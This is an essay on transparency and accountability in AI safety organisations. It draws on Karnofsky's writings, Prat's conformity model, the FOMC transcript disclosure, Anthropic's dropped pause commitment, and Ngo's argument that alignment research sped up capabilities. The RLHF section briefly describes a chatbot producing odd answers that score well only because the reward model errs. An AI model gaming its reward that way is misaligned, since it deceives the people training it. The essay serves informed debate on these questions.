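Seventy hours, less than two working weeks, seems modest for explaining a programme on which Open Philanthropy went on to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, but repeating it for every project would be a heavy burden on a group of six people. Publishing the memo that staff used to make the decision, with sensitive passages removed, would take less time. Karnofsky would probably have objected that a careless sentence in one document damages trust in all the others. To prevent this, GiveWell had most pages checked before publication by someone who had not worked on them. It also marked its guesses with phrases such as "we would guess that". A safety group could likewise label a memo as rough, although people who quote it may leave out the label.

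Publishing documents does not guarantee that anyone will examine them. In a MIRI interview, *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses* (2013), Karnofsky said that people often felt they had no time to evaluate everything GiveWell had written, so its staff also had to raise the main issues in conversation and invite questions. A group that publishes its memos and gets no response should not conclude that they contain no mistakes.

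Explanations can also hurt other people. When GiveWell wrote about its own performance, it was nearly always writing about a charity's too. It discussed drafts with charities, sometimes for months, and was reluctant to publish anything that made a charity highly uncomfortable. A charity could withdraw after seeing a draft, and the public would then learn only that it had declined to take part. These practices made it safer for charities to work with GiveWell, but they also made readers less likely to see the most damaging findings.

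By 2017 Karnofsky had a firmer rule for his own writing. He would show a draft to the people it discussed, tell them when he expected to publish, and correct any mistakes, but he would not give them control over the text. This rule would suit a safety group well, since such a group has fewer outside organisations to consider than a funder does. In a team of ten, though, readers may easily guess whose project "did not meet expectations".

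Karnofsky had a more specific concern about relations with governments. If Open Philanthropy explained how its grantees hoped to change a policy, their opponents could prepare. Publicity might also bring harassment, or offend the specialists whose private criticism he valued most. Safety groups have a similar problem with AI companies. A group that needs early access to a company's models may lose it by publishing its reasons for distrusting the company's safety plans.

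But anyone relying on the group's tests needs to know whether it is holding back for this reason. The group could keep the details of a negotiation private and still disclose what it depends on the company for. Tactical secrets also lose their value over time. Once a bill has passed or failed, its opponents gain little from reading the plan to support it.

Karnofsky also worried about being misread. He expected some people to think Open Philanthropy was anti-technology and alarmist because it worked on AI, and others to think it was obsessed with technology. He believed plenty of people quoted in bad faith, and that many who saw the quotations never corrected their first impression. One funder had told him it kept its reasons private because they were not up to academic standards and would not seem credible.

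An organisation that says nothing can still be misunderstood, because donors will guess at what they aren't told, as Larks did about MIRI. Careful wording helps, but if an organisation hedges a statement until nobody can misquote it, the statement may be too vague for anyone to prove wrong.

In these posts, an organisation's duty to explain its decisions depends on what it asks of others. GiveWell exists mainly to tell the public where to give, so Karnofsky thought it should explain nearly everything. Open Philanthropy already had its money, so he thought it needed to explain only its main choices and general way of thinking. By this standard, a safety group that asks the public for donations, or asks governments to halt AI development, owes a much fuller explanation than one that does contract work for a single client.

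The looser standard still allows a group to disclose very little. In 2016 Karnofsky planned to keep writing in detail about many grants, and to give at least the date, amount and recipient of most others. By 2022, Open Philanthropy's public write-up of a $10.7 million grant to Redwood Research gave the amount, the 18-month period and a one-sentence description of Redwood, but no reasons for the grant. This was consistent with the 2016 policy, but gave a prospective donor to Redwood almost no information.

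### How an audience can distort a decision

Another objection is that publicity may change the decision itself. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) distinguished seeing an adviser's decision from seeing its outcome. In this economic model, an adviser has private evidence about which of two courses is right and wants above all to seem competent. If the employer sees only whether the advice succeeded, the adviser has the best chance of seeming competent by being right, and so follows the evidence. If the employer also sees which course the adviser chose, the adviser may choose the one that competent people usually choose, even when the evidence favours the other. The employer then gets worse decisions and learns less about who is competent.

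In Prat's example, two situations are equally likely. Able advisers always recognise the first but can only guess at the second, while weak advisers guess at both. When the employer can see the advice, recommending what suits the first situation makes an adviser look clever whether or not it turns out to be right, so every adviser does this and is right half the time. If the employer sees only the results, advisers follow their evidence and are right five times out of eight.

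Advisers are less tempted to conform when their employer can see the outcome, though some temptation may remain. In the model, an adviser who goes against good evidence is more likely to fail, and fear of failure keeps advisers honest. Prat showed that the less likely the employer is to see outcomes, the more dangerous it is for the employer to see decisions.

A simpler example shows how this might affect a safety group and its donors. Suppose that strategy A is right with probability 0.7, and otherwise strategy B is. Half of advisers are able and always know which is right. The rest are weaker, and get a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. A weaker adviser whose signal favours B should choose B, despite A's head start:

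P(B is right, given a signal for B) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

Now suppose that donors see only the choice, and that every adviser follows the evidence. Able advisers choose A 70 per cent of the time and weaker ones 62 per cent. Donors therefore put the chance that an adviser is able at about 53 per cent if the adviser chose A (0.70 / (0.70 + 0.62)) and about 44 per cent if the adviser chose B (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38)). This tempts the weaker adviser to choose A even when B is more likely to be right.

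If donors also see the outcome, a wrong choice proves that the adviser is weaker, because able advisers are never wrong. After a right choice, the probability that the adviser is able rises to 1 / 1.8, or about 56 per cent. An adviser with a signal for B can therefore expect a reputation of 0.63 × 0.56 ≈ 0.35 from choosing B, but only 0.37 × 0.56 ≈ 0.20 from choosing A.

| What donors see | Expected reputation from choosing A | Expected reputation from choosing B |
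|---|---|---|
| The choice only | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| The choice and the outcome | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The temptation in the first row is partly self-correcting, because if weaker advisers always chose A, only able ones would choose B, and choosing B would prove their ability. Once donors understand this, the equilibrium is for both types to choose A 70 per cent of the time, so donors can't infer ability from the choice. About a fifth of the weaker advisers whose signals favour B would choose A anyway, lowering the weaker advisers' overall success rate from 80 per cent to about 78. The loss is small because these advisers know how able they are. In Prat's main model, advisers don't know their own ability, and all of them can end up making the choice that people expect.

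Safety groups are close to the case where only the choice is visible, since nobody can yet observe whether a strategy made a catastrophe less likely. On this argument, a group that publishes its strategy might drift towards what its donors already believe. But large funders often know a group's strategy even when the public does not, so keeping it from the public would leave the strongest pressure in place. The advisers in Prat's model also give no reasons for their choices, whereas a donor who can read the argument for an unpopular choice may think better of the person who made it, even before anyone knows how it turned out. Some outcomes are also visible within a year or two, such as whether a project produced the result its leaders predicted.

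### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) studies a case where people learned unexpectedly that outsiders would read what they said. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members discovered that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts after a five-year delay, and later applied the same rule to new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

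The researchers compared roughly four years before the change with roughly four years after it, following the 19 members who were serving when it happened. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a statistical method that sorts words into topics to estimate how wide a range of topics each member covered, how closely members' topics matched those of their colleagues, and how likely each member was to disagree with Greenspan. They analysed each meeting's discussion of the economy, for which members prepared, separately from its discussion of interest rates, in which Greenspan stated his preference first and the others responded.

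After 1993, members used about 30 per cent more words in the interest-rate discussion, but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Prepared speeches seem to have replaced some of the conversation. Other things also changed in those years, including the economy and the transcripts, which the Federal Reserve began to edit lightly. So the researchers also compared newer members with veterans, on the theory that people with less of a reputation have more reason to care what outsiders think. The table gives the extra change for a newer member relative to one with 20 more years' experience, as a percentage of the average up to 1993.

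| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Share of time on data | +24% | no clear change |
| Statements made | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | not measured | +3.5% |

When discussing the economy, newer members brought more data and covered topics that their colleagues did not. The researchers called this discipline, by which they meant that people prepare better when they expect an audience. When discussing interest rates, newer members spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and were a little less likely to disagree with the chairman, which is the conformity that Prat's model predicts.

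Some doubt remains about both effects. To test the method, the researchers pretended that the change had happened in October 1990. They found an increase in newer members' use of numbers when discussing the economy that was similar in size to the one after the real change, although it was not statistically significant. An older record of spoken disagreements, which another researcher had compiled by reading the transcripts, showed an effect in the same direction as the conformity finding, but it was not statistically significant either.

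Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects against each other by measuring how much the topics each member raised influenced what their colleagues talked about later. After the change, newer members had more influence, particularly on Greenspan. The researchers took this as a sign that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. The result is reasonable evidence that newer members had more to contribute, but it does not show that the committee set interest rates any better.

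A research group of ten differs from the FOMC in ways that could make conformity worse. People can see what happens to inflation and employment within a few years of an interest-rate decision, but the results of a safety group's decisions may be harder to see. Junior safety researchers may also need their next job or grant from one of a few people who will read the record. And the FOMC follows rules close to those of a federal open-meetings law, which discourage secret meetings of the full committee, whereas a small group can argue in private and then write a cleaned-up account for the record.

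However, the Federal Reserve published almost every word of its committee's meetings. The benefits were clearest when members gave prepared remarks, and the harm came mostly when they had to respond on the spot. A safety group might therefore do best to publish a written decision with its reasons and leave the discussion unrecorded. This suggestion is an extrapolation from a single committee of economists.

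### Two commitments at Anthropic

In Anthropic's early years, many people concerned about AI safety understood that it would not "push the frontier", meaning it would avoid releasing models more capable than its competitors'. Critics say Anthropic never clearly published this commitment, and some of them based their understanding on private conversations with its leaders. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and said its largest version outperformed rival models on most standard tests. People then disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise or never made one.

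Anthropic's account at the time was more qualified than the rumour. In a March 2023 public statement of its views on AI safety, it said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and begun to release it once its gap with publicly available systems had narrowed. Anthropic also argued that some safety research needed very capable models, and none of these points ruled out ever taking the lead.

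In *What just happened?*, a former OpenAI researcher credits Anthropic for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. But the researcher complains that Anthropic's staff justify their work in many ways, sometimes as alignment research and sometimes as a way to beat OpenAI or China. With so many reasons, outsiders can't easily tell which would have to fail before Anthropic changed course.

The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023, was much more definite. Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace,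 and the world could become less safe. The new version relied instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Anthropic did not keep its promise, but because the promise was public, anyone could compare the old and new versions, and Anthropic had to explain the difference. Critics can respond to that explanation by asking what Anthropic had learned since 2023 that it could not have foreseen, given that it already had competitors then. They do not first have to prove that the promise existed, the step at which arguments about the earlier understanding tend to stall.

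A company might reasonably conclude that it should avoid putting promises in writing. Anthropic received critical press coverage when it dropped a written promise, whereas the dispute about the unwritten one stayed largely among specialists. Companies will have good reason to prefer vague assurances as long as donors, recruits and governments give them nearly as much weight as written promises.

### Delay, summaries and trusted readers

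Most of Karnofsky's objections are to publishing everything immediately. They are much weaker against a group that waits until a project is over, publishes a short account, or lets a few outsiders see the full record.

Delaying publication protects tactics and negotiations while they still matter. Prat recommended keeping a decision private until people can see its consequences, and noted that even Sweden, which has a strong freedom of information law, does not require the government to release information about a decision before implementing it. But delay does not fully restore candour, since the FOMC's members changed their behaviour even though nobody outside would read the transcripts for five years.

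Five years would also be too long for many decisions about AI, because someone considering a job at a safety group cannot wait for three or four new generations of models. Publishing when a project or grant ends would make more sense. The group should fix that point in advance, since it can always find a new reason to wait. In 2016 Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy would delay even basic information about a few sensitive grants "until and unless" it had a good strategy for communicating about them, which set no time limit.

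Summaries take less time to prepare than full records and make it easier to protect individuals. In 2014 the Bank of England published minutes of its policy meetings but no transcripts, and Open Philanthropy's accounts of its general thinking were a looser kind of summary. But the organisation chooses what to leave out, so readers can't pick any claim and trace it to the evidence. A summary is more informative if it includes the options the group rejected and the best internal objection, because a flattering account would omit those first.

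A trusted reader can check a group's published summary against the full record. Open Philanthropy sometimes shared extra information with people it expected to keep it confidential, and Larks had suggested a similar arrangement for MIRI's secret work. The choice of reader matters, because someone who hopes for a job with the group, or who shares its theory of AI risk, may vouch for it too easily. The reader should at least be free to say in public that the group's reasons were unconvincing, or that it refused to hand over part of the record.

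Groups can also combine these options. For example, when MIRI began its research programme in 2017, it could have given a reader a dated note of its plans and expectations. The reader could have told donors in 2018 whether the reasons for secrecy seemed sound. When MIRI gave up on the programme in 2020, it could have published the note, with any dangerous mathematics removed, so that donors could compare what MIRI had expected with what happened.

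## Which strategic choices have been criticised, and how have the groups answered?

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained in a LessWrong post why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He criticised its plan for making AI safe and its competence as an organisation. The institute disputed much of his criticism of the plan but conceded much of the rest.

### Karnofsky against the Singularity Institute

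The institute was working towards a "Friendly" AI, a system far more capable than any person that would act on its own to pursue goals that were good for humanity. Karnofsky thought such a system would be extremely dangerous even if its designers believed they had proved it safe, because a mistake in the goals or the proof might be impossible to correct. He suggested building "tools" instead of "agents". Google Maps, for example, displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A much more capable program could likewise describe the results of various actions and leave the choice to people.

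He also thought the institute's case depended on too many claims all being true. Superhuman AI had to arrive in a particular way, its builders had to make an agent, and a theory written years earlier by a small charity had to be useful to them. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 70 per cent likely, the chance that all five hold is about 17 per cent. The steps in the institute's argument were not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but a conclusion that depends on several plausible claims can still be much less likely than any one of them.

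Yudkowsky's reply that June was mostly about tools. He argued that a program that searches an enormous number of plans and shows people the best one has already done most of the choosing. Somebody has to define "best", and people who can't understand the plan well enough to check it are relying on that definition much as they would with an agent. He added that hardly anyone in AI had proposed tools as a solution, so the institute had had little reason to answer the idea in advance.

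Later events gave some support to both men. The first general-purpose AI systems that the public used widely were chatbots, which mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers. But developers soon let them act on their own, because customers found that more useful. The writer Gwern Branwen had predicted this in 2016, arguing that economic pressure would turn tools into agents.

Karnofsky criticised the organisation for making weak arguments, lacking endorsements from impressive people with relevant expertise, and running few activities whose results could prove the staff wrong. He also thought the staff considered themselves unusually rational without the achievements to show it. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and largely agreed with the criticism of the institute's past competence. Karnofsky put this response near the top of his post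 and counted it in the institute's favour. In a longer reply that summer, Muehlhauser listed improvements he had made since taking over.

Within a year the institute had given up its annual conference, left training in rationality to CFAR, taken its present name and concentrated on mathematical research. These changes made it more like the focused research organisation that a donor could evaluate. Some were already under way when Karnofsky wrote, so it is hard to say how many he caused.

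Karnofsky later said that the lack of impressive endorsements had been the most important evidence against MIRI's views. He first heard its arguments in 2007 but took them seriously only after prominent people praised Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Relying on endorsements therefore led him to dismiss a problem he later made a priority at Open Philanthropy. The lack of endorsements was better evidence against MIRI as an organisation, since its main research programme later failed.

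### Did MIRI plan to build the AI itself?

Richard Ngo, the former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher who wrote *What just happened?*, blames Karnofsky for giving too much weight to prestige, both before and after 2015. By his account, Karnofsky ignored MIRI for eight years because it lacked prestige, then made much the same mistake by giving most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money to more prestigious institutions. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has debated AI strategy with MIRI's staff since its early years, thought this was too easy on MIRI. He said that for about as long as Karnofsky had ignored it, MIRI had planned to have a small team, with perhaps only one philosopher, build a Friendly AI that would improve itself. If Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that plan.

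An AI that improves itself could become much more capable before anyone noticed a flaw in its goals. A plan to build one would therefore have required the team to get very hard philosophical questions right, probably at the first attempt. Dai's charge is serious because the charity was warning others about this danger.

Ngo asked how Dai knew that the plan was still in place in 2016. Dai said that MIRI had stated it around 2013 and that he could find no clear retraction until much later. He also recalled Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, telling him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited system, which would carry out one decisive task to prevent disaster instead of working out what was good for humanity in general.

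In the same discussion, another reader doubted the charge because Yudkowsky has said he lost hope in 2015. Ngo suspected Dai of overstating how far MIRI meant to build the system itself, though *What just happened?* accepts that MIRI had been trying to build AGI on its own mathematical foundations. Ngo thought the plan had at least failed safely, because MIRI never completed the first step, understanding the theory of agents, and so never reached the dangerous one.

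Dai's evidence about MIRI's plan in 2016 is one recollection of a private conversation and the absence of a retraction. MIRI's secret research programme would be consistent with a plan either to build an AGI or to give the discovery to someone else. A dated public statement that MIRI had dropped or changed its earlier plan would have settled the question.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

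Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years in March 2017. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI and much less from the money, since other donors had pledged $1 billion. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy also disclosed conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

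The grant was eight times the $3.75 million that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI that year. Its first grant to MIRI, in 2016, had been $500,000. Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey explained in 2017 that MIRI's mathematical approach had not gained much support among AI researchers, and so would do little to attract new people to the field. Ngo objects that most of these researchers did not yet take the danger seriously, so Open Philanthropy was letting them judge which safety work was worth funding.

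He also argues that the grant mattered more to OpenAI than its donors intended. The $30 million was 3 per cent of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, but about 23 per cent of the roughly $133 million in donations that TechCrunch reported it ultimately received. Ngo thinks Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI credibility as an authority on alignment when people in the field might otherwise have disowned its approach.

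OpenAI probably did not depend on Open Philanthropy's grant for long. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, more than 30 times the grant. Without the grant, OpenAI might have looked for commercial money a little sooner. The argument about credibility is harder to dismiss, because researchers who cared about safety had more reason to join a company that the field's largest funder had endorsed.

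By Open Philanthropy's own standard, the grant should be judged by what Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board achieved. He held it until 2021, the year Amodei and other former OpenAI staff launched Anthropic. Boards deliberate in private, so few outsiders would know if he had stopped something reckless. In 2023 the board dismissed Altman but had to take him back within days, which suggests that seats on it gave less control than they appeared to. Ngo names Karnofsky among the influential people who have not published a retrospective on what they got right and wrong. Without one, the public can't compare what Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2017 with what Karnofsky thinks he achieved.

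### Ngo's argument about alignment research

Ngo's larger charge, made in the summer of 2026, is that alignment researchers did more than anyone else to advance AI capabilities while claiming to do the reverse. The argument has five steps:

1. Alignment researchers said they would advance alignment faster than capabilities.
2. Some of the most influential then led projects that made AI far more capable and more attractive to investors.
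3. They defended these projects with counterfactual arguments so flexible that they could have defended almost anything.
4. Other safety researchers rarely objected in public, so "alignment research" came to include work that an ambitious capabilities researcher would have done anyway.
5. Nobody should trust people with great power if they tend to produce the opposite of what they promise, or trust a community that fails to hold them accountable.

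Ngo's argument is about whether these people did what they said they would do and whether they noticed when they didn't, so it still stands if AI turns out well. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and he thinks nobody can reliably calculate that.

Ngo gives examples of the second step from all three leading companies. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to scale up from the company's first GPT model to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values with. In 2021 a team under John Schulman built WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work because a model that could look things up might be more honest. A researcher on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

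DeepMind had been more interested in training agents in simulated worlds. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and persuaded colleagues to take language models seriously. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human judgements. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant as a way to study alignment. The researchers had to create this assistant, a predecessor of Claude, before they could align it. Ngo points out that they were not making an existing product safer.

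These examples undermine the common excuse that someone else would have done the work anyway. If a safety researcher at one company says this, and the someone else is most likely a safety researcher at another company saying the same thing, they could all have held back together. That would not have stopped AI, but researchers who make this excuse overlook their own part in the competition.

The claim that safety researchers did more than anyone else is weaker. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017. Ngo himself attributes the first GPT mainly to Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. The chips came from companies with no particular interest in alignment. Ngo's history shows that safety researchers were prominent at several turning points, but he has no way to compare their contribution with everyone else's.

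Ngo includes himself among those at fault. He worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and then joined OpenAI, in large part, he says, for money, prestige and closeness to power. He also retracted one of his published examples, which criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably as they grow. He did so after readers told him that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo remained puzzled about how a team leader's paper could be published against the leader's wishes.

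### Did human feedback make ChatGPT possible?

Much of the argument is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to develop and all three companies used. The method is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write down a formula for it. In a 2017 demonstration, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip after about 900 of these choices.

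For a chatbot, people compare pairs of answers to the same question. Developers use their choices to train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score. The gap between two scores corresponds to the chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If A scores one point more than B, it is about 73 per cent. The chatbot then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, since otherwise it may produce strange answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong.

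Training a system on human feedback makes it do more of what people want, which is both a modest form of alignment and an obvious commercial advantage. Christiano defended his work on the method in a review he published in early 2023. He saw it as the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and thought researchers would struggle with harder problems until they had tried it. He also expected it to run into problems when people could no longer judge a system's work, and wanted to study ways to help them do so. As for capabilities, he argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more valuable.

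Ngo finds this too defensive. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. Ngo cites InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 application of human feedback to GPT-3, as evidence against this. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model. He also cites Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which he says was not trained on human feedback and behaved erratically.

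InstructGPT is good evidence that the whole training process made models much more pleasant to use, but it is less clear that the result answers Christiano. Ngo believes the larger model in the comparison had already been trained on good examples, but OpenAI's summary refers only to GPT-3. If the comparison was with the original GPT-3, it could not separate the effect of human feedback from that of good examples, since InstructGPT was trained on both. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, also told Ngo that the result was probably exaggerated because the model had been trained on the preferences of the people judging it.

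Google's experience gives Christiano some further support. In 2021 it announced LaMDA, a conversational model improved with human ratings and examples but without reinforcement learning, so chatbots were coming anyway. But Google did not release LaMDA to the public at the time, and the release of ChatGPT drew billions of dollars into the field. Christiano may be right that his technique was not essential, and Ngo may also be right that safety researchers helped bring the boom forward.

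Christiano, Irving and their colleague Jan Leike had presented human feedback as a step towards scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on work too difficult for them to check unaided. Ngo thinks scalable oversight mostly never arrived, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems. If he is right, the companies benefited commercially from human feedback long before scalable oversight made AI safer.

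### The overhang argument

Safety researchers have also defended speeding up AI, arguing that waiting could be more dangerous. Waiting could build up an "overhang", a stock of unused potential such as powerful chips that nobody has yet learned to use well. If careful researchers avoid easy improvements now, someone may later make them all at once, and AI could pass through its most dangerous stage too quickly for anyone to respond. Christiano made this argument about human feedback and about investment. He preferred a world where training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to one where it cost $1 billion, because in the second world somebody could suddenly spend ten times more.

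An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a system's capability is the sum of its hardware and software points, hardware gains one point a year, and the dangerous stage runs from 10 points to 12. In the first case, researchers also gain one software point a year from the start. In the second, they do no software work for four years, then catch up at three points a year. In the third, they also wait four years, but then gain only one point a year.

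| What researchers do | Dangerous stage begins | Dangerous stage ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once | Year 5 | Year 6 | 12 months |
| Wait four years, then catch up quickly | Year 5.5 | Year 6 | 6 months |
| Wait four years, then go at the ordinary rate | Year 7 | Year 8 | 12 months |

If others can quickly make up the missing work, waiting adds six months before the stage when AI is capable enough to study but not yet out of control, and shortens that stage by six months. That could do more harm than good. If the work simply takes time, waiting adds two years without shortening that stage.

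Ngo thinks the last case is the natural assumption and that anyone who expects rapid catching up should have to show why. His stronger objection is that people applied the argument to almost every input. They used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, always assuming that something else would limit progress later. Eventually only hardware was left as a limit, and it has not stayed fixed either. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

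He recalls Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that better algorithms would relieve a hardware overhang. When he later heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The two positions are hard to reconcile, although Altman could have changed his mind.

One reader defended the overhang argument, saying that Ngo had measured the wrong thing. The reader said the argument is about how fast AI improves at a given level of capability, and doesn't deny that early work brings that level closer. This is a fair correction, and the second row of the table shows how the argument could be true, but that doesn't mean AI was in that situation. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and disagrees with Ngo on many things, thought the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

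### Would AI be safer if they had stayed away?

Marks gave the most detailed reply to Ngo. He said that in Christiano's position he would have made the same choices, and that if those choices had made things worse, he should change his own. But he did not think Ngo had shown that they had made things worse, because Ngo had listed ways safety work made AI more valuable and assumed that the work's benefits were close to zero.

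The benefits Marks had in mind were practical: current systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, they often reason in ordinary language that people can read and monitor, and they are somewhat useful for work whose answers a computer can't check, such as investigating another AI's behaviour. He also thought alignment work would inevitably help companies sell AI, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults. On this view, the mere existence of a capabilities externality proves little, and it should be treated as a drawback to weigh against these benefits.

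Ngo agreed that several things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck. He declined to do the full accounting Marks wanted because he doubts anyone can do it honestly. This doubt is consistent with his attack on counterfactual arguments, but it also limits his conclusion. If nobody can calculate what would have happened otherwise, then nobody, including Ngo, can show whether safety researchers did net harm or net good. He can claim only that their reasoning was too convenient to trust, and his best evidence for this is the overhang argument.

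His readers also disagreed about which alternative to compare the field with. One thought it plausible that alignment would be further ahead, at today's level of capabilities, if everyone worried about safety had refused to do capabilities work. Another replied that this compares the field with an ideal version of itself. If the field had never existed, companies might have built much the same systems with less attention to safety.

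A simpler explanation for why alignment has progressed less than capabilities is that capabilities were easier. Researchers can measure whether a model answers more questions correctly, and customers will pay for the improvement, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a future superintelligence will be safe. A group that worked equally hard on both would therefore make more progress on capabilities, without being dishonest. Telling people that AGI is important and possible will also always lead some of them to try to build it.

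This explanation is a better defence of the outcome than of the choice of projects. If researchers knew that capabilities were easier than safety, they had a reason to be wary of work that mixed the two. Some groups did hold back. Jan Kulveit, whose Prague group studies how complex systems of AIs and people behave, said that in early 2023 the group discussed promising ways to get more out of language models and decided not to write them up. He said the group got almost no credit for this, and for some time had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A researcher who had urged EleutherAI not to publicise a method for getting models to reason step by step now doubts that this made any difference, since others found the method anyway.

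Some safety problems may also need no help from charities. AI companies will fix faults that embarrass them or drive away customers, and they usually have to do so before they can sell the next model. A safety researcher who fixes such a fault early may just let the company move on to the next model sooner. If customers can't see a problem, though, the company may ignore it until it is too late. This is perhaps the most useful version of Ngo's criticism, because it helps researchers choose projects without having to work out the whole course of AI development.

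Other readers thought it good for safety-minded people to run a leading company. They argued that somebody will build powerful AI, and that its builders should understand the danger. One added that campaigners for a pause owe much of their credibility to warnings from the companies' own leaders. Ngo replied that the argument for leading can become circular. A company may justify racing by saying it will use its lead responsibly, then refuse to slow down because less responsible rivals would overtake it. He thinks Amodei's early work at OpenAI helped to create the race that Anthropic now says it must join. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its written promise to pause fits this worry, though a company might also do this if its rivals really were less careful.

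Marks thought that helping a favourite AI company go faster, even in the name of safety, was very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world. To check that he was not doing this himself, he asked whether he would be glad for every developer to know about his research. He admitted that he had recently been publishing less of it, which might be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished research was routine, some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and some was commercially valuable enough that he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing it. Outsiders could not apply the same test to Anthropic without knowing what it had held back and why.

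### Seventeen experts on their movement's mistakes

Euan McLean's interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* show how little agreement there was inside the field about what it had done wrong. He put a standard list of questions to 17 experts, changing the wording a little as he went. He chose people who differed in opinion and background, who had some seniority, and whom he could easily find. All of them took the possibility of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. When he asked about big mistakes, they raised these complaints:

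| Complaint | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| The field relied too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| It was too insular | 8 |
| It communicated badly with the wider world | 6 |
| The existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was probably bad | 5 |
| Its members did not think independently enough | 4 |
| It was too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development was a mistake | 3 |
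| It neglected the public and government policy | 3 |

McLean did not ask every person about every complaint, so the numbers show only how many people thought of a problem and considered it important. Many of the others, or none, may have agreed with the three who mentioned policy. The sample included nobody from MIRI, so the numbers also can't be read as a verdict on it.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended MIRI's theoretical work, saying that researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. One reader of the interviews thought they could still have started experimenting earlier with narrower systems. Very strong Go-playing programs had been available since about 2017, and researchers later found ways to beat such programs by exploiting their blind spots.

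Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, thought groups such as MIRI had been too secretive, and took secrecy as a sign that research was not very good. She argued that secret research loses outside criticism, as MIRI had itself predicted, and that people with impressive results are more tempted to share them. But a group that takes infohazards seriously has the most reason to withhold its most impressive results.

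Several complaints contradicted each other. Four people thought some of the movement's voices were too extreme or strange, while David Krueger thought it was too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. Three people opposed a pause, and only Holly Elmore, who campaigns for one, supported it. Some blamed the field for helping to create the AI companies, but Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good by releasing ChatGPT and drawing politicians' attention to the subject. A group could not satisfy all of these critics, but it could at least say which of them it disagreed with and why.

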